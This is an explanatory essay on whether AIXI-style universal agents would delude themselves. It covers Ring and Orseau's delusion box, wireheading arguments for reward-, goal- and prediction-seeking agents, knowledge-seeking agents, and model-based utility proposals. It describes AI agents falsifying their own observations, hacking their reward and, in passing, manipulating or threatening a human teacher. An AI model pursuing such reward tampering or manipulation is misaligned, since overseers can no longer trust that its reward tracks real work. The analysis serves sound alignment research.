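# Would an AIXI-style agent that values the true state of the world refuse to be deluded?

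## What is an AIXI-style agent, and what could a deluding machine change in it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. His longer exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), presents it as a combination of two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to act when the probabilities governing the world are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes how to predict from data when they are unknown. AIXI starts out ignorant, considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

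AIXI receives its reward as a number, along with everything else it observes. Agents that keep the rest of AIXI's design but maximise something other than reward belong to a wider family that researchers call universal agents.

Researchers have used these agents to study self-delusion. Suppose such an agent finds a machine that would make its world seem better than it is. Whether the agent uses the machine depends on what the agent values and on which part of the agent the machine would change. Both points are hard to state without some of the formalism.

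### The loop, the prior and the plan

The agent outputs an action $a_1$, the environment returns an observation $o_1$, the agent outputs $a_2$, and so on. An observation includes everything the agent receives, such as a camera image, the position on a chess board, or the reward if there is one. The history, $h$, is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. The agent has only this history to go on and cannot look up the state of the world separately.

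In this theory, an environment is a computer program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints observations. The agent does not know which program it faces, so it begins with all of them as candidates. A program is consistent with a history $h$ of actions and observations if, given the actions in $h$, it prints exactly the observations in $h$. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write $Q_h$ for the set of programs consistent with $h$. The agent learns by removing programs from this set as new observations rule them out.

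AIXI gives each program $q$ a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the universal prior. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces it to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the data, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. If the agent has history $h$ and takes action $a$, the probability that observation $o$ comes next, $\rho(o \mid ha)$, is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs which print $o$ at that point.

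With these pieces, Ring and Orseau define the agent's choice in three lines:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} \; v_t(ha)$$

In the first line, the agent takes the action with the highest value $v_t$, where $t$ is the time at which it is deciding. The second line defines the value of an action as the average value of the longer histories $hao$ that might result, weighted by the probability of each observation. The third line defines the value of a history as its utility $u(h)$, multiplied by a weight $w$ for how much the agent cares about that moment, plus the value of the best next action. The second line gives that action's value, one step further into the future, and the calculation repeats until it reaches a horizon beyond which $w$ is zero.

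For AIXI, $u(h)$ is the latest reward in $h$. Ring and Orseau obtain different agents from the same three lines by changing only $u$ and $w$. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists. In all these cases, $u$ takes a history as its input, so it scores what the agent has done and seen. A state-valuing agent, whose utility depends on the actual state of the world, needs a further construction.

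### A two-step example

Suppose a reward-maximising agent lives for two steps, both of which count fully ($w = 1$). It can pull a lever or press a button. Only two programs are left on its list, both unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic easy. In program A, which is 2 bits long, the lever always gives a reward of 0. In program B, which is 3 bits long, the lever always gives a reward of 1. The button gives 0.4 in both.

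The weights are $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and $2^{-3} = 1/8$, so A has probability 2/3 and B has probability 1/3. If the agent had only one step to act, it would compare 1/3 for the lever with 0.4 for the button and press the button.

With two steps the answer changes. Suppose the agent presses the button first. It receives 0.4, as both programs predicted, and strikes off neither. It then faces the one-step choice again and presses the button again, for a total of 0.8. Now suppose it pulls the lever first. With probability 1/3 it sees a 1, strikes off A, and pulls the lever again for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 it sees a 0, strikes off B, and falls back on the button for a total of 0.4. The average is

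$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.4 \approx 0.93,$$

which beats 0.8. The agent pulls the lever.

This agent needs no special instruction to explore. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, actions that reduce an agent's uncertainty tend to raise its long-run reward, so the value calculation favours them.

### Two assumptions

After seeing a 0, the agent switches to the button because its history $h$ contains the entry "lever, 0". The three lines take that entry as given. They assign a probability to every possible next observation, but not to the possibility that $h$ is wrong.

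This is the assumption of perfect memory, which means that the agent always has its true, complete history and nothing can change it. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring call this history the agent's memory and note that theoretical models usually make it perfect by granting the agent unlimited resources. Perfect memory ensures that the agent accurately remembers what it received, even if what it received was misleading, such as a forged photograph.

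The theory also assumes that the agent's memory and code lie outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its actions adapt to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that maps histories to actions. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Events in the game can kill the player's character without altering the player's brain.

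Few people defend this as a description of real agents. Ring and Orseau call it a strong and unrealistic assumption. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that some states of a real environment may damage an agent's internals, and that an agent could then change itself through its environment.

The two assumptions are related, since a world that cannot reach the agent's memory cannot forge it. But one can give them up separately. Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory while its code stays safe. An embedded agent has neither protection, because its memory, code and computation are all part of the world it acts in.

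### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

No computer can run AIXI. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives two reasons. AIXI sums over all programs, and it measures an environment's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness, add that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments on its own list. Choosing exactly optimal actions, rather than approximately optimal ones, may be as hard as the level that logicians label $\Delta^0_3$, two levels above the computable. This matters for the dualism just described because it means that no program on AIXI's list contains an exact copy of AIXI, so the agent cannot consider the hypothesis that it is, exactly as it stands, part of the world.

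Hutter named incomputability as AIXI's major drawback. To address it, he defined AIXItl, a reduced version that works within fixed limits on computing time and program length. Others have since built rougher approximations. Hutter reported in a 2012 overview that one of them learned Pacman, TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

There are reasons to study the full version apart from such successes. Ring and Orseau observe that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes them useful for thinking about the limits of computable ones. Everitt and Hutter argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning, so real agents may converge on it as they grow more capable. They also warn against inferring too much about practical systems from results for ideal ones.

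An AIXI-style agent is useful for studying self-delusion because it rules out poor reasoning as the cause. A limited agent may delude itself because it failed to foresee what the machine would do. An AIXI-style agent weighs every computable possibility and plans without error, so if it still uses the machine, the fault lies in what it is trying to maximise.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the theory does not specify a language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how harmful this choice can be by constructing a "dogmatic" prior, which makes it very probable that any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the chosen policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays sufficiently above zero, so it never discovers that its belief about departing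 is false. Even with a less extreme prior, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not in general the value of those it leaves untried.

So an AIXI with an unlucky prior might avoid a deluding machine all its life because it expects, without evidence, that using the machine would turn out badly. Its avoidance would not show whether its goals favour delusion. Claims that a universal agent would use or refuse such a machine are best read as claims about an agent that has already learned what the machine does.

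### What the machine might alter

In the lever example, if program A is true, the lever gives nothing, and an agent that pulls it would receive a 0 without interference. A deluding machine could interfere at three places.

A deluding machine could alter the incoming observation by turning the 0 into a 1 on the wire before it reaches the agent. The history now reads "lever, 1", which is a true record of what the agent received. With only two programs on its list, the agent strikes off A and wrongly settles on B. A full universal agent's list also includes programs in which the lever yields nothing and a device on the wire shows a 1, because a world with such a device is just another computable environment. That agent can therefore suspect the device, test for it, and plan to avoid or exploit it. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives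 them, is the standard model of this case. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the same interference as a function between the "inner" reward, which reflects the true state of the world, and the reward that the agent observes.

The wire could instead carry the true observation while the stored history is false. The agent receives its 0, but before its next choice something changes the record to "lever, 1", a counterfeit memory. The agent pulls the lever again, expecting 1, and gets 0, when the button would have given 0.4. The long list of programs helps much less here, because each program is a hypothesis about how the world turns actions into observations, not about how the record came to contain what it does. Orseau and Ring compare such an agent to people, who generally don't suppose that someone has tampered with their memories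 and who act on what they think they know. After the second pull the record reads 1 and then 0. Neither A nor B would print that, so an agent with only those two hypotheses would have none left. The full list always contains some program that prints the sequence, so a universal agent would carry on with a stranger hypothesis about how the lever works.

The third possibility is that the machine leaves the observation and the record accurate but changes the rule by which the agent forms its beliefs and goals. If the machine changes how the agent handles evidence, so that B keeps its weight even though it does not fit the history, the agent keeps believing in the lever despite seeing the evidence against it. If the machine replaces the utility function with one that counts every pull as a 1, the agent also keeps pulling, but without any false beliefs. It is doubtful that this second case counts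 as delusion, but it belongs in the discussion because a machine that cannot improve the world, or even its appearance, might still lower the agent's standards.

Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report models changes of this last kind as policy corruption, in which the state of the world and the agent's own action may change the agent's policy at each step. They distinguish between agents that account for these later changes when predicting the results of a plan and agents that plan as if their policy would stay fixed. Their 2016 paper covers only agents that subvert their evidence or reward, and leaves self-modification to a companion paper.

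Whatever the machine changes, an onlooker may see the same outcome, an agent pulling a lever that does nothing. But an argument about one kind of change does not easily carry over to another. A proof that an agent would leave its observations alone may assume perfect memory, in which case it does not apply to a machine that edits the agent's memory.

### Choosing delusion and suffering it

It also matters who switches the machine on. If the choice is the agent's, it compares the value of using the machine with the value of leaving it alone, judging both by the beliefs and utility function it has before it chooses. Whether somebody else could delude the agent depends on whether the tampering would leave evidence in the agent's history and whether the agent could act on that evidence in time.

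Much of the work on self-delusion considers only delusion that the agent chooses. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper explicitly assumes that the agent observes the true reward unless it deliberately takes a self-deluding action. They call this assumption very natural, and it is for a designer who controls the reward channel, but it rules out tampering by anyone else. The memory changes that Orseau and Ring consider, however, may be accidental, like amnesia after a car crash, or made by another agent for its own purposes. They give hypnosis and drugs as human parallels.

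An agent might refuse every deluding machine it is offered and still be deluded by one that somebody installed without its knowledge. Caring about the true state of the world would give it a reason to look for tampering, but not the ability to find it.

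## Which universal agents would falsify their own observations?

A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon discover that it can do both by driving in circles. Ring and Orseau use this example to show how easily an agent can earn high utility in a way that nobody intended. They then consider a more drastic shortcut, in which the agent changes what its own sensors deliver. A capable agent can do this because it has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors, so it may not need to change the rest of the world.

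### How the delusion box works

To model this power, Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts, an inner environment and the delusion box, which sits between it and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment emits an observation $o^e_t$, the box transforms it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes the program $d_t$ as part of its action, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The box runs $d_t$, and the inner environment receives $a^e_t$, such as "pull the lever". At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. If the agent sends it the program "replace the reward with 1", a lever that gives a reward of 0 will appear to give 1. The inner environment has no access to this program, so nothing in it reacts to the falsification.

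The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and it has to discover the delusion box as it would anything else about its world. Ring and Orseau write $P(DB)$ for the probability the agent assigns to the environment containing a delusion box, and they assume that it has explored enough to make this probability high enough for their arguments.

The name "delusion box" is slightly misleading, because the agent need not have any false beliefs. It remembers its whole history, including every program it sent to the box, so it can set its reward to 1 and still know that the lever gave no reward.

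Ring and Orseau ask which of four universal agents would use the box. The agents differ in their utility $u(h)$ and in which future moments they count.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Moments that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
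| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, minus the prior weight of the programs still consistent with $h$ | Only the moment $m$ steps ahead | Not consistently |

The paper presents these verdicts as "statements" supported by "arguments", which it describes as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Some arguments are more rigorous than others.

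### The reward-maximising agent

The case of the reward-maximising agent is the simplest. Its reward arrives as part of its observation, so the box can change it.

To find out when the agent would do this, compare the value per step of using the box with the value of leaving it alone. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets the maximum reward of 1. If the box does not exist, the attempt may earn nothing. So the value of using the box is at least

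$$P(DB) \times 1.$$

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. Let $r$ be the reward it expects in that case if the box exists. If the box does not exist, allow it the best possible reward, 1. The value of leaving the box alone is then at most

$$P(DB) \times r + (1 - P(DB)) \times 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - r).$$

The agent will certainly use the box once the first quantity exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives $P(DB)(2 - r) > 1$, or

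$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If the agent expects an honest reward of 0.6, the threshold probability is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that expects no reward from honest work, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. At $r = 1$ the threshold is 1, because falsification cannot increase the reward.

The agent starts using the box no later than the threshold, and may well start sooner. The derivation assumes that a world without a box yields the maximum, which favours honesty. If that world also yields 0.6, and a failed attempt yields 0, the agent uses the box as soon as $P(DB)$ exceeds 0.6.

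Given the agent's beliefs, this argument is close to a proof, but it assumes that $P(DB)$ gets high enough, and AIXI does not always explore enough to ensure this. An agent that explores better is less likely to miss the box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses one such agent, BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed. It maximises reward most of the time but switches to a burst of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from one. With suitable discounting of future rewards, the value of its policy, averaged over time, converges to the best achievable value in any computable environment.

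In a world with a delusion box, the best achievable reward is 1 at every step. If the inner environment never gives a reward above 0.6, the agent can approach that value only by using the box. Better exploration fixes a weakness in AIXI, but here it makes the agent more likely to falsify its observations.

Making the agent more careful about changing itself does not help either, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau remark that this design would not prevent the agent from using the box.

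### Hutter's case against wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it obtains reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The term recalls experiments such as Olds and Milner's in 1954, in which rats could stimulate their own reward circuitry.

In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain living among people. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. He asks whether the robot would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answers, "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)", referring the reader to Ring and Orseau's paper. He offers this as a hint, adding that many such answers probably depend on the robot's upbringing and that the subject is essentially unexplored.

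His reason is sound for a drug that kills. Suppose the robot plans 100 steps ahead and expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work, for a total of 60. Hacking its reward gives it 1 per step, but it then neglects its battery and gets nothing once the battery runs down. The robot should refuse to hack if the battery lasts 50 steps, since it would get only 50, but should accept if the battery lasts 70 steps, since it would get 70.

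The delusion box has no such drawback. Ring and Orseau note that the agents in this part of their paper are immortal and so lose nothing by using it. (When they later let the environment overwrite the agent's code, the reward-maximising agent comes to resemble one that only tries to survive.) Even Hutter's robot could use a box safely if the box falsified the reward but not the battery reading. The robot could then walk to the charger when necessary and still receive the full 100.

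Hutter disagrees with Ring and Orseau less than he seems to. His robot refuses to hack its reward only because hacking would shorten its life, and it would accept a false reward from a method that did not.

A robot that leaves its wiring alone might still corrupt the source of its reward. Hutter's list includes manipulating or threatening the teacher. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts that he had already discussed this possibility in his 2005 book on AIXI. The teacher really does send the reward, so no box is involved, but the reward no longer tracks what the teacher wanted.

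Later work has tended to side with Ring and Orseau. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites them for the claim that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward, and concludes that nobody can make it solve arbitrary tasks. This goes further than Ring and Orseau's argument supports, because their argument applies only to an agent that has come to consider a delusion box likely enough.

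### The goal-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau argue that giving the agent a goal instead of a reward would not stop it from falsifying its own observations.

Their goal-seeking agent can achieve its goal at most once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge. Building one takes ten actions, but the box can display a picture of one in a single step. The value of the honest route is at most $2^{-10}$, and the value of using the box is at least $P(DB) \times 2^{-1}$. The agent therefore uses the box once

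$$P(DB) > 2^{1-10} = \frac{1}{512},$$

or about 0.002. In general, the threshold is $2$ raised to the power of the length of the shortest satisfying string of observations minus the number of actions that the honest route takes. If the forgery takes as long as the real work, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to cheat. But forgery is usually quicker, and then even a very doubtful box is worth trying.

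In Ring and Orseau's definition, the goal-seeking agent's utility is a function of its observations alone, $u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$. The agent's designer may have had a bridge in mind, but the agent's utility depends only on bridge-like observations, which the box supplies in full. The agent's use of the box is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that a state-valuing agent, whose utility depends on whether the bridge exists, would refuse it.

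### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, and it too prefers to write that observation itself. The argument depends on how many mistakes the agent must make before it can predict well. With one-bit observations, each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining programs, measured by weight. The agent therefore makes roughly $n$ mistakes before it learns a hypothesis with prior weight $2^{-n}$.

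Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, while environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-3}$. The agent might make 100 mistakes before it learns exactly how the world works, but only about three before it learns that the world contains a box. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it can program the box to output endless zeros and predict every one. It never needs to find out what the inner environment is doing, and trying to would only lead to more mistakes.

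This argument is less rigorous than the one about reward, because it relies on approximate error counts and does not compare the two plans over a definite horizon. But its conclusion is hard to avoid if the inner environment is complex and the horizon is long.

### Who has to go blind

The three agents that use the box lose different amounts of information by using it. The reward-maximising agent's observation consists of a reward and other information about the world. Only the reward affects its utility, so it can set the reward to 1 and leave the other information unchanged, which still lets it see that the lever yields nothing.

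Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally cannot do this. A goal-seeking agent must replace the observations its goal depends on, and a prediction-seeking agent must replace any it would otherwise fail to predict. Both therefore block out the real world, though the goal-seeking agent needs to do so only until it has satisfied its goal.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. They think the two blinded agents resemble humans more closely.

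### The knowledge-seeking agent

Only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid falsifying its observations. Its utility rises as the prior weight on programs consistent with its history falls, so it looks for observations that rule programs out.

The numbers from the prediction example show why the box is of little use to the agent. Trying the box once or twice may be worthwhile, because the result can eliminate the programs that contain no box. But if the agent then has the box print zeros forever, every program with a working box prints those zeros too, so the weight of the remaining programs can never fall below $2^{-3}$. By studying the inner environment instead, the agent can bring that weight down towards $2^{-100}$.

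This is why Ring and Orseau conclude only that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The agent also loses nothing by using a program that preserves information, such as one that swaps black and white in a camera image.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent can easily fake rewards by planting something in its environment. It cannot give itself new knowledge this way, because it already knows what it planted.

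The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is a function of its history, as it is for the other three agents, so an agent whose utility depends on its observations won't necessarily falsify them. That depends on whether the agent can write the observations that would score well. An agent that seeks reward can write "reward 1", but the knowledge-seeking agent needs observations that surprise it, and it can't be surprised by what it wrote itself.

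Ring and Orseau make this argument only for a fully informed version of the agent. This version already knows the true environment when it forecasts the results of its actions, but it still scores those results by how much they would have taught an agent that started out ignorant. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their later claim that the learning agent will avoid constant use of the box relies on that expectation.

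In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) partly closes the gap by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the value the learning agent achieves converges to the optimal value. A learner that kept blinding itself while there was still a lot to discover would fall short of that value. However, the proof covers only deterministic environments, and this restriction turned out to matter.

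### The agent that watches static

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare forever at a television showing static. He added that one could well regard this as self-delusion.

In the earlier example, a lever always gives 0 (program A, with probability 2/3) or always gives 1 (program B, with probability 1/3). Suppose there is also a screen that shows black or white at random, with equal probability in both programs. The agent can find out which program is true by pulling the lever once, but watching the screen tells it nothing about this.

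An entropy-seeking agent prefers the action whose result it is least able to predict. If it plans one step ahead, it values action $a$ at

$$-\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\log_2 \rho(o \mid ha).$$

This comes to 1 bit for the screen and about 0.92 bits for the lever, so the agent watches the screen. Ring and Orseau's original measure, the negative of the remaining probability, ranks the two actions in the same order. Even an agent that had pulled the lever would return to the screen, because the lever would give no more information, while the screen would still give 1 bit each time.

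The noise problem also weakens the conclusion about the delusion box. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent knows what its program will output. But if the box could generate random bits, an entropy-seeking agent could program it to produce noise at least as unpredictable as any observation from the inner environment. The agent would then have a reason to use the box permanently.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by changing what it maximises. Their version seeks information about which environment is the true one. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, expresses its utility as the drop in the agent's uncertainty about its hypotheses. If $w_\nu$ is the current probability of environment $\nu$, the one-step value becomes

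$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(o \mid ha)}{\rho(o \mid ha)}.$$

This measure compares the probability each hypothesis assigns to an observation with the probability the agent assigns to it overall. Both programs assign a probability of one half to the screen showing black, and so does the agent, so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. The screen is therefore worth nothing, while the lever is still worth 0.92 bits. A coin-tossing delusion box would also be worth nothing once the agent knew how it worked.

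In a deterministic environment, $\nu$ gives probability 1 to whatever happens, so the new formula reduces to the old one. The two kinds of knowledge-seeker therefore coincide when every environment on the list is deterministic, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. The original agent is attracted to noise only when the environments can be random.

Orseau and colleagues show that the repaired agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also behaved as expected in their toy experiments. Avoiding traps matters because a trap can work like a delusion box. An agent stuck in a state where it received the same observation whatever it did could predict its future perfectly. A prediction-seeking agent would benefit from this, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have nothing left to learn.

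Leike and Hutter found that an entropy-seeking agent can also go wrong in environments that may end. In their example, one action distinguishes two equally likely environments but returns an observation only a tenth of the time. The other action returns the same observation in both environments half the time. Otherwise, the environment ends. If the agent leaves the probability of ending out of its entropy calculation, the informative action scores about 0.43 and the useless one scores 0.5. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 raises the informative action's score to 1 and lowers the useless one's to 0, so the agent chooses the informative action.

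These failures show that an agent will refuse to fake knowledge only if its measure of knowledge is right. Orseau suspected, but said he was not completely sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking. The repaired agent may be as resistant as it seems, and it needs no teacher. But its only task is to explore its world, so it would study the bridge site thoroughly and have no reason to build the bridge.

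## How can a universal agent be made to value the true state of the world?

A designer who wants a bridge built, not just studied or displayed, needs a utility function that depends on whether the bridge exists. The three lines that define a universal agent's choice don't allow such a function, because their utility $u(h)$ depends only on the history.

One response is to keep $u(h)$ and write it more carefully. In the LessWrong post *universal agents and utility functions*, Anja pictured AIXI as trying to raise some bars on a screen without being able to connect them to any pattern in its environment. She replaced the reward with a utility for each possible history, including the agent's own actions. Mennen (2012) replied in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that this helps only a little. A function that takes actions into account can penalise those that look like tampering, but the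 prohibition would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any gap.

### Programs with no common vocabulary

The agent's hypotheses are programs, and the values a program keeps in its working memory while it runs could stand in for the state of the world. Some of these values may describe things that no observation reveals. For example, a program that simulates a building site might store the position of every girder, including those behind the camera.

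A utility function could read those values if we specified where each program stores them. But one program on the agent's list may track particles, another may update a grid of coloured cells, and another may store only a table of camera images, with no representation of the girders they show. AIXI doesn't require these programs to use the same format, and few of them will have a variable that means "bridge". Reward avoids this problem because it arrives in the same part of every observation, whichever program produced it.

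Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an agent that is supposed to make diamonds to illustrate the difficulty. Its designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon atoms have six protons and protons consist of quarks, but quarks might consist of something else. Even a designer who knew exactly what a diamond was might not know how to find one inside the agent's model of the world. Faster computers wouldn't help with either problem, because someone would still have to tell the agent what to look for.

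### Computing utility from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent should first work out what its world is like and then compute utility from the resulting model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental model of the house, though he had built that model from past observations. He could also watch a film without being deceived because he knew it was make-believe, so what he saw changed his model of an imaginary world and not his model of the real one.

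In the formal version, the agent picks the single program that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior weight and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it would produce the history. Call the winner $q_0$, and let $z$ be a possible history of its internal states. The designer supplies a function $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ that scores what happened inside the model, and the agent averages over everything that might have happened there:

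$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

If the designer cares about only one yes-or-no fact, the sum has only two terms. Suppose the value is 1 if the dogs are content and 0 if they are not, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to their being content when the house is quiet. The utility of a quiet evening is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

Hibbard's programs can contain random events, unlike those in the standard definition of AIXI, so one program can represent an unpredictable world. He pointed out that this change doesn't affect Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box. His solution depends on making the utility a function of $z$.

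The formula is still, in a sense, a utility over histories. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the model comes from the entire history, so any utility computed from the model must also depend on the entire history, even if the designer cares only about the present state. When the agent discovers that its bridge is a painted screen, its best model changes, and a situation that had scored well now scores badly.

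Supplying $u_{q_0}$ is the difficult part, since nobody knows $q_0$ when they design the agent. A programmer can write both the model and the utility for chess in advance, but Hibbard concedes that a model-based utility is impossible for a world about which nothing is known. He places the physical world between these cases, because the designer knows that it contains people, buildings and businesses, and can describe them to the agent with text, images and recordings. A person might be specified by name, address and photographs. The agent then searches its learned model for matching structures. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching.

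A young agent has no good model to search, so until some step $M$ Hibbard gives it a separate training utility that rewards learning. The agent then switches to the mature, model-based utility function, or to a mixture of the two if it needs to keep learning.

He argued for the whole design using two small example environments, but acknowledged that examples do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. Both environments are too simple to contain any redundancy, so a preference for short programs, which normally helps an agent generalise, makes no difference in them.

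### Giving a utility to the program itself

Mennen proposed the more direct approach of giving the utility function a program and a sequence of actions as its input, reasoning that together they determine everything that happens.

AIXI's usual formula does not mention individual programs, because it has already added up their weights to get a probability for each observation. Mennen undid that step. If the agent lives for $m$ steps and is now choosing its action at step $k$, each possible future contributes

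$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}} \big(r(o_k)+\dots+r(o_m)\big)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where the sum runs over programs that would print exactly those observations in response to those actions. With the programs visible, he could replace the rewards:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}} U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-|q|}$$

The agent plans as before, averaging over observations and choosing the best action at each step. It still uses observations to discard programs, but it no longer tries to maximise anything it reads from them. $U$ must run the program with the given actions and score the overall desirability of everything that happens.

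Mennen assumed that $U$ has an upper and a lower bound. Peter de Blanc had shown in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) that, under his assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility is unbounded. This happens because very short programs can describe very large payoffs, and the payoffs can grow faster than the programs' weights shrink.

An agent that never dies needs another condition. In Mennen's example, an agent can choose $a$ or $b$ at every step. If it first chooses $b$ at step $n$, its utility is $1 - 1/n$, and if it never chooses $b$, its utility is 0. At each step the agent would do better by choosing $b$ later, so it never chooses $b$ and its utility is 0. Mennen excluded such cases by requiring that when two sequences of actions agree for longer and longer, their utilities in any given program must come closer and closer together.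 He proved that under this condition the agent achieves the highest expected utility available. A designer who rejected the condition could have the agent start by picking a policy within a tiny margin of the best and then follow it forever.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose only two programs are left on the agent's list. In program R, which is 10 bits long, a bridge stands in front of the agent's camera. In program F, which is 12 bits long, a painted screen stands there instead. Both programs print the same observations whatever the agent does.

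The prior weights of R and F are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, so R is four times as probable as F, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If $U$ is 1 with a bridge and 0 without, the expected utility of keeping things as they are is 0.8. Abandoning the site and building a smaller bridge elsewhere would be worth only 0.5 in either world, so the agent should stay where it is.

But if the programming language made R 12 bits long and F 10, the probabilities would be reversed, so staying would be worth only 0.2 and the agent should leave.

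Evidence usually makes such choices less important by eliminating wrong programs. Here it cannot, because any observation that eliminates R also eliminates F. Even if the agent watches the bridge for a thousand years, the odds will still be four to one. This doesn't matter to AIXI, which would receive the same rewards in both worlds. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour already depends on the choice of language. A state-valuing agent depends on that choice in a further way that experience cannot remove.

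No experiment can distinguish R from F, although one might if the two programs had agreed only up to now. *AIXI and Existential Despair* points out that two models can predict equally well and still lead the agent to very different actions. If those models predict different results for an action the agent has not tried, it may be able to find out which is right by trying it.

Hibbard's agent and Mennen's also act differently in this example if the value of the smaller bridge is raised to 0.9. Mennen's agent leaves, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Hibbard's agent stays, because it selects the single most probable program, R, and gives the existing bridge its full value of 1. It would take the doubt into account only if its chosen program contained both possibilities as a random event. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard thought his conclusion about wireheading also held for a mixture of models,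 and with a mixture this difference between the two agents would disappear.

### Must someone list the delusions?

Mennen claimed that an agent built in his way is in no danger of wireheading. A commenter objected that he had only rephrased the problem, because someone still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box, or $U$ will score them wrongly.

The reply was that AIXI already handles this. Some programs send the agent the same data another program would, while doing something else in the background. The list of programs AIXI considers includes both the imitating programs and the ones they imitate, so the agent weighs each separately.

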